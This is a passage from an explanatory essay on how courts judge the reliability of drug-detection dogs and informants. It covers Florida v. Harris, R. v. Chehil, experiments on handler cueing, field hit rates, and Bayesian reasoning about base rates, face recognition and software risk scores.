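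Wheetley searched the truck and found none of those five drugs, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid, antifreeze and iodine crystals, which are ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked the drug at home and could not go more than a few days without it. Prosecutors charged him with possessing the pseudoephedrine. While he was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

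Harris asked the trial court to suppress the evidence from the first stop. Wheetley testified that in 2004 Aldo had completed a 120-hour police course with a different handler and earned a one-year certification from Drug Beat, a private company that tests police dogs. A certification means that a dog has passed a test under controlled conditions. Aldo's had expired the year before the first stop, though Florida law did not require one. Wheetley and Aldo had taken a 40-hour refresher course together in 2005 and trained for four hours a week, with Wheetley hiding drugs in some vehicles or buildings and leaving others empty. According to the monthly logs, Aldo always found the drugs and received the higher of two possible marks, "satisfactory", every day.

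Wheetley's field record of what Aldo's alerts led to on patrol was much less complete. It covered only the alerts that led to arrests, so it left out the failures, just as an officer's boast about an informant's ten good tips leaves out the bad ones. He explained the two alerts at Harris's door by saying that Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on the handle.

The trial judge accepted the search, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed in 2011. It held that training and certification alone could not establish a dog's reliability, and that the state must present:

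- the dog's training and certification records, with an explanation of what they mean;
- its field record, including alerts after which nobody found drugs;
- evidence of the handler's own training and experience;
- any other objective evidence the officer had about the dog's reliability.

The Florida judges cared most about the dog's field record. They thought it might show that the dog could not tell drugs from a lingering smell, or that the handler was cueing the dog, which means signaling it to alert, perhaps without knowing it. Under their ruling, an officer who had not kept full records, such as Wheetley, could never have probable cause based on his dog's alert.

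### A presumption that the defendant can rebut

The US Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Florida court had created the kind of rigid checklist that *Gates* had abolished for informants. She wondered how the Florida court would deal with a rookie dog, which has no field record. By oral argument, even Harris's lawyer had stopped defending the list as a constitutional requirement.

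Instead, the Court held that courts can presume, subject to any conflicting evidence, that a dog's alert provides probable cause if a "bona fide organization" has certified the dog after testing its reliability in a controlled setting. The same applies to an uncertified dog that has "recently and successfully" completed a training programme that evaluated how well it finds drugs. If the defendant does not contest this evidence, the court should find probable cause.

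A defendant may contest the evidence of a dog's reliability by cross-examining the handler and calling witnesses, including experts. He may argue that the testing standards were too lax, that the methods were faulty, or that the dog or handler did badly in the tests. He may also ask about the dog's history in the field, which the Court said "may sometimes be relevant". He may challenge the particular alert, for example by showing that the officer cued the dog or that the dog and handler were working in unfamiliar conditions. The judge then weighs all the evidence under the usual standard for probable cause.

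Aldo's certification had lapsed, so the state had to rely on his training. The Court found it ample, mainly because Harris's lawyer had not challenged it at the hearing. Harris later asked the Supreme Court to consider whether enough of Aldo's tests had been blind, meaning that the handler did not know where the drugs were and so could not cue the dog. The Court refused because he had raised the issue too late. The question was a good one because Wheetley had hidden the drugs for the weekly exercises himself, so the logs could not rule out that Aldo was responding to his handler as well as to the smell of drugs.

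The day after Kagan's opinion, the UNC School of Government told North Carolina lawyers in *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* (2013) that a trained and certified dog's alert would now normally establish probable cause, even without records of good work in the field. In a second *Harris v. State* decision later that year, the Florida Supreme Court withdrew its earlier ruling.

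### The dispute over field records

The Court rejected the compulsory list and also declined to treat a field record as the best evidence where one exists. It said that such records have "relatively limited import" in most cases, for two reasons.

Kagan noted that field records miss a dog's failures to find drugs. If a dog walks past a car full of cocaine without alerting, the officer normally lets the car go and nobody learns of the mistake. Field records also count many correct alerts as mistakes, because the drugs may be too well hidden for the officer to find, or the dog may have smelled drugs that are no longer there. Kagan quoted a police dog manual's example of four skiers who smoke marijuana in a car park before going up the mountain. A dog that alerts to their car five minutes later has done its job, even though the car contains no drugs. In a controlled test, the examiners know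 where the drugs are, so they can tell a right alert from a wrong one.

The point about missed drugs is true but has little to do with probable cause. A driver with no drugs in her car is affected by how often the dog alerts to cars like hers, not by whether it misses drugs in someone else's. In the invented example of 1,000 cars, the dog missed five that had drugs in them. If it had missed 50 with the same alerts, its hit rate would still have been 32%, because a hit rate counts only alerts. The Court partly admitted this when it called false alerts "more relevant here", but it still treated missed drugs as a reason to distrust the records.

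Leftover smell is a more serious problem. A log that records every empty search as the dog's mistake will make an accurate dog look unreliable. The Florida judges were wrong to treat a response to lingering odour as a failure of the dog's training. But a judge has to decide how likely the search was to find something, and the skiers' car was empty whether or not the dog was right about the smell. The Court answered that a well-trained dog's alert "in the usual case" still makes it fairly probable that police will find drugs or evidence of a drug crime. It gave no figures for this claim about real searches, and a full field record is the obvious place to look for them.

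Leftover smell is also a convenient excuse. Wheetley's explanation was plausible because the driver cooked methamphetamine, but a handler could give the same explanation after any fruitless search and could rarely be proved wrong.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Place* and *Caballes*, which let police conduct a sniff without any suspicion because a sniff supposedly reveals only whether illegal drugs are present. According to *Harris*, a good dog alerts to an odour whether or not the drugs are still there, so an alert can also reveal something legal, such as driving a car that smells of the previous owner's marijuana.

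Phipps has a different objection to the presumption. The Court allowed defendants to argue that a certification programme is too lax, but it gave judges no standard for deciding this and did not define a "bona fide organization". Phipps expects courts to keep accepting every programme presented to them, and proposes a uniform minimum standard for certification. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had urged the Court to require that detection techniques in general be backed by research and national standards. The Court instead trusted police departments' own interest in accurate dogs, since an inaccurate dog wastes officers' time and exposes them to needless risk. Police do have that interest, but a wrong alert mostly harms the driver, who has to wait at the roadside while officers search her car.

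Before *Harris*, lower courts differed widely on what proof of a dog's reliability they required. Phipps describes one federal trial court in Kansas that was satisfied by a trained and certified dog with an accuracy rate above 50%, while the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a handler's testimony without any records. *Harris* set no minimum accuracy rate. It also left police with little reason to keep a full log, because a record of failed alerts gives defence lawyers material for cross-examination, and a department that records only arrests, as Wheetley did, can still rely on the presumption. The Florida court's rule was too rigid, since it would have excluded a dog with excellent blind test results and no patrol history, but it did make the state bear the consequences of missing records.

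### Boris and the Canadian approach

Seven months after *Harris*, the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with the same issues in a different order in *R. v. Chehil* (2013). Police reading the passenger list of an overnight flight from Vancouver to Halifax noticed that Mandeep Chehil was travelling alone on a one-way ticket. He had paid cash, bought the last ticket sold and checked in one bag. They had a dog named Boris sniff the bag. Boris alerted, and the police arrested Chehil and found three kilograms of cocaine.

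In Canada a sniff is a search. Since two decisions in 2008, police have needed reasonable suspicion before they use a drug dog, though they don't need a warrant. The court in *Chehil* thought that the ticket, the cash and the rest of the pattern met that standard. After an alert, a Canadian court adds it to the evidence that already pointed to the suspect, and asks whether the total amounts to "reasonable and probable grounds", roughly the Canadian counterpart of probable cause. In *Caballes* the alert alone had to justify the search. The same dog will usually be right more often under the Canadian rule, because the police have already screened out most of the people who aren't carrying drugs.

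The Canadian judges also considered the individual dog's reliability. They agreed with *Harris* that only a controlled test can identify a false alert for certain, and that no single kind of record should be compulsory. But they also found field results helpful, and said handlers should keep records of both tests and fieldwork. The court said a search method that catches "an inordinate number of innocent individuals" cannot be reasonable, because an unnecessary arrest harms a person's privacy and dignity. For the same reason, it treated an alert as worth less in a place where many belongings carry traces of drugs. The dog has made no mistake in such a case, so its general record should not suffer. This approach is better than the American one because it separates the dog's skill from the value of its alert.

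Boris's reliability rating depended on which alerts were counted and what counted as a success. The trial judge rated him 50% reliable on the day because he alerted both to Chehil's bag and to a cooler with no drugs in it. Two alerts are far too few to rate any dog, and the higher courts rightly rejected the figure. They relied instead on four controlled exercises, in which Boris was 99% accurate, and on records of 178 deployments over two and a half years. In the field, 87.6% of his alerts had led to drugs, drug residue or signs that drugs had recently been present. Those signs included the owner's admission of recent drug use, drug paraphernalia, and sums of cash between $9,000 and $84,775. The share of alerts that led to actual drugs could not have been higher than 87.6% and was probably lower.

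The police arrested Chehil before they opened his bag. A civil liberties group argued that an alert should justify only a quick look inside, and that police should make an arrest only if the look confirmed the alert. The court left this question for another case because neither side had raised it. It also declined to set national testing standards for dogs, which it considered desirable but a job for Parliament.

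*Call Off the Dogs*, an article on the Canadian law, argues that research since these rulings has undermined their assumption that sniffer dogs are highly accurate. It proposes requiring reasonable and probable grounds before a sniff, the same standard police must now meet for an arrest. That rule would eliminate most sniffs, because officers who already had that much evidence would seldom need a dog.

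### The case for the dog

In the best defence of drug dogs, *Defending the Dog*, Bambauer (2013) concedes that they are often wrong but compares them with other evidence police use. She cites research showing that when police build a drug case in the ordinary way and get a search warrant, they find drugs 38% to 61% of the time. The lowest estimate she gives for dogs, from a newspaper's count of traffic stops, is 44%. An affidavit that describes a man pacing nervously with bloodshot eyes also rests on a probability, because some people who fit that description are innocent. Nobody has counted them, so this kind of evidence isn't criticised the way dogs are.

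Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Arizona, thinks the important difference is who suffers from the mistakes. An officer's hunches fall on people who look suspicious to officers, while a dog's random errors could fall on anyone, provided the police use it evenly across the population. She calls such errors "refreshingly democratic". She also suspects that much of the hostility to drug dogs is really hostility to drug laws. In a survey of 69 Americans, 60% of those asked about a perfectly accurate drug dog thought its sniff violated privacy, compared with 26.5% of those asked about an equally accurate dog that looked for dead bodies.

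Her comparison is fair, and it shows that frequent mistakes don't make a dog's alert worthless. But the argument about fairness holds only under conditions that these cases do not meet, because the police did not choose their targets at random. Wheetley brought Aldo to the truck of a nervous man who had just refused a search, and the Halifax police chose Chehil from a list. If the officer picks the car, the dog's mistakes affect people the officer already suspected. Cueing would make this worse, because the alert might then repeat the officer's hunch. Bambauer acknowledges this danger and says that evidence of it could justify abolishing dog units. She adds that her argument applies equally well to detection technologies that lack a dog's eagerness to please.

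She also warns that even an accurate dog may greatly increase the number of innocent people searched, because it can alert several times a day, while officers build up suspicion slowly. The hit rate doesn't show this increase. She proposes that each department set a limit on extra fruitless searches and use its dogs only as often as that limit allows. She also wants departments to record where each sniff took place and what every alert led to, and to publish the records or at least give them to anyone whose car they searched. This is much the same log that the Florida court demanded, although she is the most committed defender of the drug dog.

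## How often do informants and detection dogs turn out to be right?

Bambauer's proposed log would show how often a department's dogs are right, but few departments publish anything like it. Most of the evidence on dogs comes from experiments and police counts of what officers found after an alert. Experiments can identify false alerts with certainty, as the courts in *Harris* and *Chehil* noted, while police counts cover real searches. Researchers can hardly run experiments on informants, so the closest substitute is a count of what police found when they searched based on an informant's tip.

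### When handlers expect a scent

The best-known experiment is about cueing. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 dogs with their handlers. According to AviationPros, thirteen were drug dogs, three were bomb dogs and two were trained in both. UC Davis Health (2011) reported that the searches took place in a church, where nobody was likely to have kept drugs or explosives. Each team made eight short searches. The researchers told the handlers that each area might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the spot in some areas.

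In fact there were no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was a mistake. Some areas had the red paper, some had hidden food or toys to attract the dog, some had both and some had neither. Handlers reported 225 alerts over 144 searches, and only 21 searches had none. The paper did not raise the total number of alerts, but handlers reported more of them at the marked spots than elsewhere. The paper also influenced the location of alerts more than the food and toys did. A dog has no reason to care about red paper, so the handlers' beliefs are the most likely explanation.

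The total of 225 alerts is a poor guide to how often dogs make mistakes on the street. A researcher had told every handler to expect scents, which is a stronger prompt than most officers get at the roadside. The experiment had no comparison group of handlers who expected no scents, so it cannot show how many of the alerts came from expectation. The evidence about where alerts occurred is better, because the same teams searched with and without the paper.

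The researchers also recorded only what the handlers called out, and nobody separately observed what the dogs did, as DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. Some dogs may have sat down because their handlers slowed near the paper, and some handlers may have seen an alert in a dog that was only sniffing. A driver faces the same search either way, but a police force would have to correct the dog's training in the first case and the handler's judgement in the second.

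Dog handlers and their associations reacted angrily to the study, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. Lit later called it "a real career-ender" in another NPR report, carried by WSIU. Ensminger and Papet (2011) objected more calmly in *Cueing and Probable Cause*. They thought defence lawyers should not use the experiment to argue that alerts never justify a search, but they accepted that cueing is a real danger.

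Ensminger and Papet also describe how courts have handled claims that a handler cued the dog. In a Nebraska case, an expert noticed on the video of a traffic stop that the handler raised his hand just before the dog sat. The judge watched the video and agreed that the alert was unreliable. An Iowa court rejected a similar claim, reasoning that the handler could have cued his dog to the right spot only if he already knew the drugs were there. Ensminger and Papet rightly call this illogical. A handler who only suspects that drugs are in a certain spot can still cue the dog to it, and some suspicions are correct.

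### Later tests of what handlers know

DeChant and colleagues tested a milder kind of expectation. They asked 20 professional teams and 39 teams that do scent detection as a sport to search three areas each. The first two areas each contained one target and the third contained none. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. They told the others only that there were three areas to search.

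If expectation caused the false alerts, the uninformed handlers should have called more of them in the empty area, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Knowing less did lead the sport teams to spend over a minute longer in the empty area, and it led their dogs to look back at the handlers about three times as often.

This result is compatible with the church experiment. Nobody told these handlers that a scent was present, and both groups reported similar expectations in a survey afterwards. Each group also had only ten professional teams, so the researchers could have missed even a fairly large difference. Together, the experiments suggest that a firm belief that drugs are present can affect where handlers report alerts, while ordinary uncertainty may not. An officer who fetches a dog because a nervous driver has refused a search is somewhere between uncertain and convinced.

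The overall error rate is more worrying than the comparison. Eight of the 20 professional teams, or 40%, called an alert in the empty area, although nobody had misled them. With so few teams, the true rate could be from about 20% to over 60%, but even the low end is well above the error rate handlers usually claim in court. Two sport handlers called an alert there after finding both targets, although they had been told there were only two.

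The researchers also had a judge who knew the target's location watch the team in some searches and face the wall in others. Accuracy was similar in both. But this judge was a researcher who knew about unintended cues, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a police trainer tests a colleague.

A dog's performance may also depend on its handler. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, researchers tested nine detection dogs with two different handlers. The dogs found fewer targets with the second handler, and three found none. In *Harris*, Aldo had earned his certificate with a different handler, so it was evidence about his work with that handler.

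### How accurate are trained dogs in tests?

Drug dogs did well in the largest of these experiments. Jezierski and colleagues (2014) ran 1,219 tests with 164 Polish police dogs, mostly Labradors and German shepherds. The dogs correctly indicated the hidden drug in 87.7% of tests, gave a false alert in 5.3%, and failed to find the drug within ten minutes in the remaining 7%. Marijuana was the easiest drug to find, followed by hashish, amphetamine, cocaine and heroin. German shepherds did best and terriers did comparatively badly.

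Accuracy varied widely with the setting. Dogs gave correct indications 83.2% of the time in rooms, whether or not they knew the room, but only 63.5% of the time outside cars and 57.9% inside them. The overall average is higher than all three figures because it includes other tests. American court cases involving these dogs are most often about cars, so a high average from indoor tests may overstate how reliable a roadside alert is.

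The 5.3% figure is also easy to mistake for a false-positive rate, which measures how often dogs alert when no drug is present. The three results add up to 100%, which means that every test had a drug to find, so the tests can't show how often the same dogs would alert to a clean car.

Rice and Velasco, in *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds*, also found correct alert rates above 90% when they tested drug dogs where they normally trained. False alert rates were 4% for Belgian Malinois and 11% for German shepherds, a difference that could be due to chance.

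Dogs can do much worse on an unfamiliar test. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 working bomb-dog teams at three American sites against a national standard published in 2022. To pass, a team must find 90% of the targets and keep false alerts below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day would have passed. The best found 88% of the targets, and 46 teams found less than 70%.

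Much of this seems to come from what the dogs had practised. Four of the six required explosives are hard to obtain, so many teams rarely train with them. In one test at the first site, the researchers taped the parcels shut, as a bomber presumably would, and teams found one of the explosives only 5% of the time, compared with 67% on the second day. FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* adds that handlers often knew where the explosives were during training, so they could have cued the dogs without realising it.

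Teams can also achieve a high find rate by calling alerts more readily. The teams at the second site found the most explosives but also had the most false alerts, 13% on the standard tests and 15% in more realistic scenarios. Accepting more false alerts may be sensible when the alternative is missing a bomb, but it is harder to defend for drug dogs, whose false alerts lead officers to search innocent people's belongings.

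### Traffic stops in Illinois

The Chicago Tribune (2011) examined three years of traffic-stop records that suburban Illinois police departments had sent to the state. Officers found drugs or drug paraphernalia after 44% of dog alerts, which Bambauer used as her lowest estimate for dogs. When the driver was Hispanic, the rate was 27%.

Cueing could produce such a gap if handlers were more suspicious of Hispanic drivers and passed that suspicion on to their dogs. The gap could also arise even if the dog responded to all drivers' cars in the same way. If officers called for a dog on weaker grounds when the driver was Hispanic, a smaller share of the Hispanic drivers' cars it sniffed would have contained drugs, so a larger share of its alerts to those cars would have been wrong. The records are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the errors did not fall evenly on everyone,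 contrary to Bambauer's hope.

### Crowds in New South Wales

The longest public record comes from New South Wales, Australia, where police walk dogs through crowds at festivals, stations and bars. A law that took effect in February 2002 clarified and widened this power, and required the state's Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, to monitor it for two years. Of the people police searched after a dog alerted, 74% had no drugs, according to PrivacyTools, which cites the Ombudsman's resulting *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006).

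Later figures have come out mainly through questions in the state's parliament. The first row below is from InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023), the second from Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025), and the last two from a minister's answer in NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026).

| Period | Type of search | Searches after an indication | Drugs found | Share |
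|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to June 2023 | General and strip | Over 94,000 | About 23,000 | 25% |
| 2014 to 2023 | Strip only | 6,716 | 2,713 | 40% |
| 2024 | Strip only | 355 | 217 | 61% |
| 2025 | Strip only | 213 | 132 | 62% |

The rise from 40% to 62% could reflect more selective strip-searching rather than better dogs. Under police procedure quoted by Redfern Legal Centre, an indication alone is not enough for a search. Officers must first question and observe the person, then decide whether to strip-search. In 2025 they strip-searched people after 213 indications, compared with an average of about 670 a year in the decade to 2023. If they kept these searches for the people who looked most suspicious, the share that found drugs would rise even with the same dogs. The 25% figure includes ordinary searches, so it is the better guide to what usually follows an indication.

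According to the same records, police found drugs in 40% of the strip searches that followed a dog's indication between 2014 and 2023, but in only about 11% of those that did not. The comparison is rough, because some of the other searches may have been for weapons or stolen goods. Still, it fits Bambauer's argument that a dog that is often wrong can do better than an officer's unaided judgement.

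How well the dogs perform also depends on what counts as success. Parliament gave police these powers mainly to catch dealers, but the NSW Ombudsman concluded that the dogs were "an ineffective tool for detecting drug dealers". Most of the drugs they found were very small amounts of cannabis for personal use. In 2025, the 213 strip searches led to 19 charges of supplying drugs and, by March 2026, five convictions.

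Some of the searches that found nothing may not have followed a real alert. Redfern Legal Centre describes the case of Raya Meredith, which a court heard in 2025. At a music festival, a police dog sniffed in her direction and walked on, but officers stopped her, strip-searched her and found nothing. If police logged that search as following an alert, it would appear in the figures as the dog's mistake.

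### How much can leftover odour explain?

Some of the people searched in New South Wales who had no drugs on them probably still smelled of drugs, as the skiers' car did in Kagan's example. The figures therefore can't support InDaily's claim that dogs "incorrectly detect" drugs three times in four. In principle, leftover odour could explain anywhere from none to all of the empty searches. Ensminger and Papet say that in the field it can be difficult or even impossible to tell leftover odour from cueing or a simple mistake.

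Experiments make it unlikely that leftover odour explains every false alert. It is an implausible cause of 225 alerts in a church, or of alerts by two in five professional teams in a room with no target. In a case that Ensminger and Papet describe, an Arizona judge reasoned similarly that even if leftover drugs had caused almost all of one dog's false alerts on patrol, they could not explain its false alert during certification.

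Leftover odour could explain the whole gap between Hispanic drivers and the average in the Illinois figures only if it were much more common in Hispanic drivers' cars, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

Dogs may also respond to the smells of lawful items that they have learned to associate with a reward. The bomb dogs that Karpinsky and colleagues tested gave the most false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers use the pens to label samples and the bags to store explosives, so the dogs had probably smelled both alongside explosives many times. A handler who attributed such an alert to leftover explosive would have no way to discover the mistake.

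Leftover odour is a good explanation for some empty searches, but nobody knows how many. More police forces could narrow the uncertainty by asking people, after an empty search, whether they had recently been in contact with drugs, and recording the answers separately from drug finds. The records for Boris, the dog in *Chehil*, included such admissions but counted them as successes.

### What police find on an informant's word

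The most detailed count for informants comes from Benner and Samarkos (2000), in *Searching for Narcotics in San Diego*. They took every second search warrant issued by judges in the city's main court district in the first half of 1998, and studied the 122 for drugs. Nearly two-thirds relied at least partly on an informant the affidavit did not name.

Police carried out about three-quarters of the 122 warrants. They found the drug they were looking for in 65% of those searches, and some drug in 74%. Only 49 of the searches involved an unnamed informant, and police found the drug they were looking for in 59% of these. The rate was 82.4% (14 of 17) when they searched within five days of getting the warrant, and 46.9% (15 of 32) when they waited longer.

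Delay can make an accurate informant look wrong, just as leftover odour can make an accurate dog look wrong. An informant may be right on Monday that there is crack in a flat, but the dealer may have sold it by the following Tuesday. When police waited five days or more to search for crack, they found it in only 3 in 16 searches. A judge who counted every empty search against the informant would be blaming him for the officers' delay.

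These hit rates also overstate the informants' reliability, because police had usually checked the tip. Where an informant was the only important source, officers had arranged a controlled buy in 95.6% of cases. In a controlled buy, they search the informant, give him money, watch him go into the building, and search him again when he comes out with drugs. This is far better corroboration than Detective Mader had in *Gates*, because it tests the claim about drugs directly, though nobody sees what happens inside. In one case, a controlled buy and the informant's bare accusation were the only grounds for the warrant, and the officers found nothing.

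The hit rate excludes the quarter of warrants that police never used, 95% of which involved informants. Some of the suspects may have moved or been arrested. Others may never have had drugs, but there is no way to tell because nobody searched.

Searches under warrants based on a dog's alert succeeded even more often, at 91.7%, but that appears to be only 11 searches out of 12. Most were of packages, and all the successful ones found marijuana, the drug that dogs in the Polish tests detected most easily. Officers had probably already judged the packages suspicious before they brought the dog, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a dog would be right about a random car or people in a festival crowd.

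In other American counts, searches under warrants have usually recovered evidence more than 80% of the time, while searches without a warrant have done so as rarely as 12% of the time, even though the officers claimed to have probable cause. "Evidence" may include scales or cash, so 80% is not necessarily better than San Diego's 65%, which covers only the drug the police wanted. Still, the range shows that "probable cause" describes searches with very different chances of success.

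### What the judges in San Diego could see

Judges in San Diego learned little about the informants' accuracy from the affidavits. Most affidavits gave the number of arrests that an informant's earlier tips had led to, which ranged from 2 to 50, but 29% gave no number. No affidavit listed a conviction, even for informants whom police had known for more than a year. Benner and Samarkos traced this to the software that officers used to write affidavits, which had no field for convictions.

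In half of the cases that involved an unnamed informant, the officer who swore the affidavit didn't know the informant and was repeating what a colleague had said, so no officer in those cases had sworn from personal knowledge that the informant existed. Most descriptions of controlled buys were standard paragraphs. When the researchers asked one judge how he could tell from such a paragraph that the buy had been done properly, he replied, "You don't. You have to trust the officer."

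Judges also had little chance to learn from results. After a search, officers must bring the court a list of what they took, but in 37% of cases the judge who signed for it was not the one who had issued the warrant. The review itself also doesn't seem to filter out many bad tips. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah and found that judges approved about 98% of them and took a median of three minutes to review each one. The high approval rate could mean that police bring only strong cases, but three minutes is very little time to find the weak ones.

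### Informants in wrongful convictions

Informants have a much worse reputation than the San Diego figures suggest, largely because they have helped convict innocent people. *The Snitch System* (2005), by Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, examined 111 people who were sentenced to death in the United States and later exonerated. Informants had given false testimony in 51 of the cases (46%), making such testimony the leading cause of wrongful conviction in that group. *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined the first 250 people cleared by DNA testing in the United States and found informant testimony in 21% of their trials.

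Both percentages measure the share of convictions already known to be wrong that involved an informant, not how often informants are wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of informants who testified truthfully against guilty people, and no one keeps that total. The exonerations would look the same whether informants lied in 50 trials out of 100, which would make them nearly worthless, or in 50 out of 50,000, which would make them very reliable.

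The count of known lies is incomplete too. A court usually exonerates someone only after years of work by lawyers, and often only because there is still evidence to test in a laboratory. Lawyers are most likely to do this work in murder and rape cases, and much less likely to do it after a guilty plea to a drug charge. These studies also leave out informants whose lies led to a fruitless search and no arrest.

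The informants' role was often different too. Many were prisoners who claimed, in return for a lighter sentence, that a cellmate had confessed. Police cannot check such a claim by searching a flat, as they can with a drug tip. The exonerations do show that a determined liar can deceive the police, a prosecutor and a jury, even under cross-examination, which is a good reason to doubt that a judge reading an affidavit for three minutes would catch the lie.

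### Test scores, field results and the leading cases

Drug dogs score around 90% in many tests, but in the Illinois and New South Wales figures, police find drugs after between a quarter and two-thirds of alerts. In the Polish tests there was always a drug to find, while most people in a festival crowd have none. That difference alone can give a dog with a good test score a poor hit rate. Leftover odour and handlers' expectations probably widen the gap further.

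Karpinsky and colleagues found that teams that did well on the standard tests generally also did well in more realistic scenarios, such as searches of piled luggage. This suggests that a good test can identify the better teams, which gives some support to the Supreme Court's faith in certification. But the researchers had planted the explosives in the realistic scenarios too, so a judge cannot tell from the result what share of a team's alerts on patrol will be right.

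The judges in the leading American cases had very little of this evidence. In *Draper*, the Court had only the agent's testimony that Hereford had been accurate, and in *Gates* it had no track record for the informant. In *Caballes*, the only error rates were those Souter had collected from other cases. By the time of *Harris*, the church experiment and the Tribune's analysis had been public for two years, but Kagan's opinion relied on neither and drew mainly on Aldo's training records.

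The Canadian judges in *Chehil* were better informed, because they could compare Boris's test results with a record of his work in the field.

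## What does an accuracy rate say about one particular person?

The judges in *Chehil* knew that Boris had been 99% accurate in controlled exercises. They still had to decide how likely one particular bag was to contain drugs, which also depends on the base rate. Bayes' theorem combines the two figures.

### From an accuracy rate to a hit rate

Suppose a source signals for 90% of people who are carrying drugs and 5% of people who aren't. Police use it on 1,000 people, of whom 10 are carrying drugs, a base rate of 1%. The source signals for nine of the 10 carriers and about 50 of the other 990 people. Only nine of those 59 or so signals are right, so the hit rate is about 15%.

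The theorem rests on the fact that there are two ways to count those nine people. One is to start with everyone who has drugs and keep the share for whom the source signals. The other is to start with everyone for whom the source signals and keep the share who have drugs. Since both counts must agree:

share of people signalled × hit rate = base rate × share of true cases signalled

Dividing both sides by the share of people signalled leaves the hit rate alone on the left. The people signalled are the right signals and the wrong ones added together, so the full rule is:

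hit rate = right signals ÷ (right signals + wrong signals)

Here, right signals equal the base rate times 90%, and wrong signals equal the innocent share times 5%. The table shows the rule's results for the same source at three base rates.

| Base rate | Right signals per 1,000 people | Wrong signals per 1,000 people | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |

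The source performs identically in every row. The hit rate changes only because the police point it at different people.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. This source is 18 times as likely to signal for a carrier as for an innocent person (90% divided by 5%), so a signal multiplies the odds of drugs by 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before a signal and 18 to 99 after it, which is a probability of about 15%.

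Even a very accurate source can have a low hit rate. In *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, Goldberg (2013) imagines a dog named Bandit that never misses cocaine and wrongly alerts to only 0.2% of clean cars. If one car in 10,000 contains cocaine, Bandit will alert to that car and to about 20 clean ones, so only about one alert in 21 is right.

People often misread accuracy rates, for human witnesses as well as for dogs. Kerr (2011), in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, retells a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness to a hit-and-run says the taxi was blue. He identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the taxi was blue is about 41%, though many people conclude that it is 80%. Out of 100 taxis, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones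 blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so only 12 of the 29 taxis he called blue would be blue.

### A face search among a million photographs

A large database makes the problem worse. In an invented example, suppose police use face recognition software to compare a shop camera's picture of a thief with a million photographs. The software wrongly matches an innocent person once in every 100,000 comparisons. There is an even chance that the thief's photograph is in the database, and if it is, the software always finds it.

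A million comparisons at that error rate produce about ten innocent matches. The thief adds one more match in half of such searches. Over two searches, the police would get about 20 innocent people and one thief, so any one match has about a 5% chance of being right. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the software rejects 99.999% of innocent faces.

It helps somewhat if the software returns only the closest match, since the thief probably looks more like himself than a stranger does. But in half the searches he isn't in the database, and the software will almost always return one of the ten or so lookalikes instead. The top name therefore can't be right much more than half the time, however well the software ranks the faces. A larger database doesn't solve this either. With ten million photographs there would be about 100 innocent matches, so even if the thief were certain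 to be included, he would be one match in about 101.

Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face can help far more. Say the thief dropped a pass showing that he works at a warehouse with 200 employees. The chance that the software would wrongly match even one innocent employee is about 1 in 500, so if the matched man works there, he is almost certainly the thief. A detective who compares the two pictures and agrees that they look alike adds much less, because the software selected the photograph for that resemblance.

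### Counting the same fact twice

That detective is close to double counting, which means treating one piece of evidence as two. Goldberg gives the example of a face recognition system whose matches are right 42% of the time. It matches a wanted bank robber to a pedestrian who seems nervous and walks briskly past the police. If officers normally run the system on random passers-by, his nervousness is extra evidence. But if they normally run it on people who already seem nervous, the 42% already reflects nervousness, and a judge who adds it again counts it twice.

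Goldberg's officers at least know whom they chose to scan. The law professor Michael Rich raises a harder version of the problem, in which an officer adds an observation to an AI system's score but cannot tell whether the score already includes it.

Suppose software gives a parcel a 30% chance of containing drugs, and an officer then learns that the sender paid in cash, which is three times as common for drug parcels as for others. If the software's estimate did not already include the payment method, the odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, which is a 56% chance. If it did, the chance is still 30%. In that case, an officer who adds the cash in good faith counts it twice, and the inflated figure could meet a judge's idea of probable cause without new evidence.

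A list of the software's inputs would help, but it might not show whether the score already reflects cash payment. Software with no record of how people paid may still use which counter took the parcel, and if most customers at that counter pay cash, the score includes some of the effect. Officers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the score accounts for everything. If an officer recognises the sender as a baker who posts cakes every Friday, and the software has no record of that, the parcel is less suspicious than its score indicates.

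The reliable remedy is to count how many parcels contained drugs among those that scored about 30% and whose senders paid cash. A police force can do this only if it keeps a field record of both the scores and what officers noticed.

### Should courts use the numbers?

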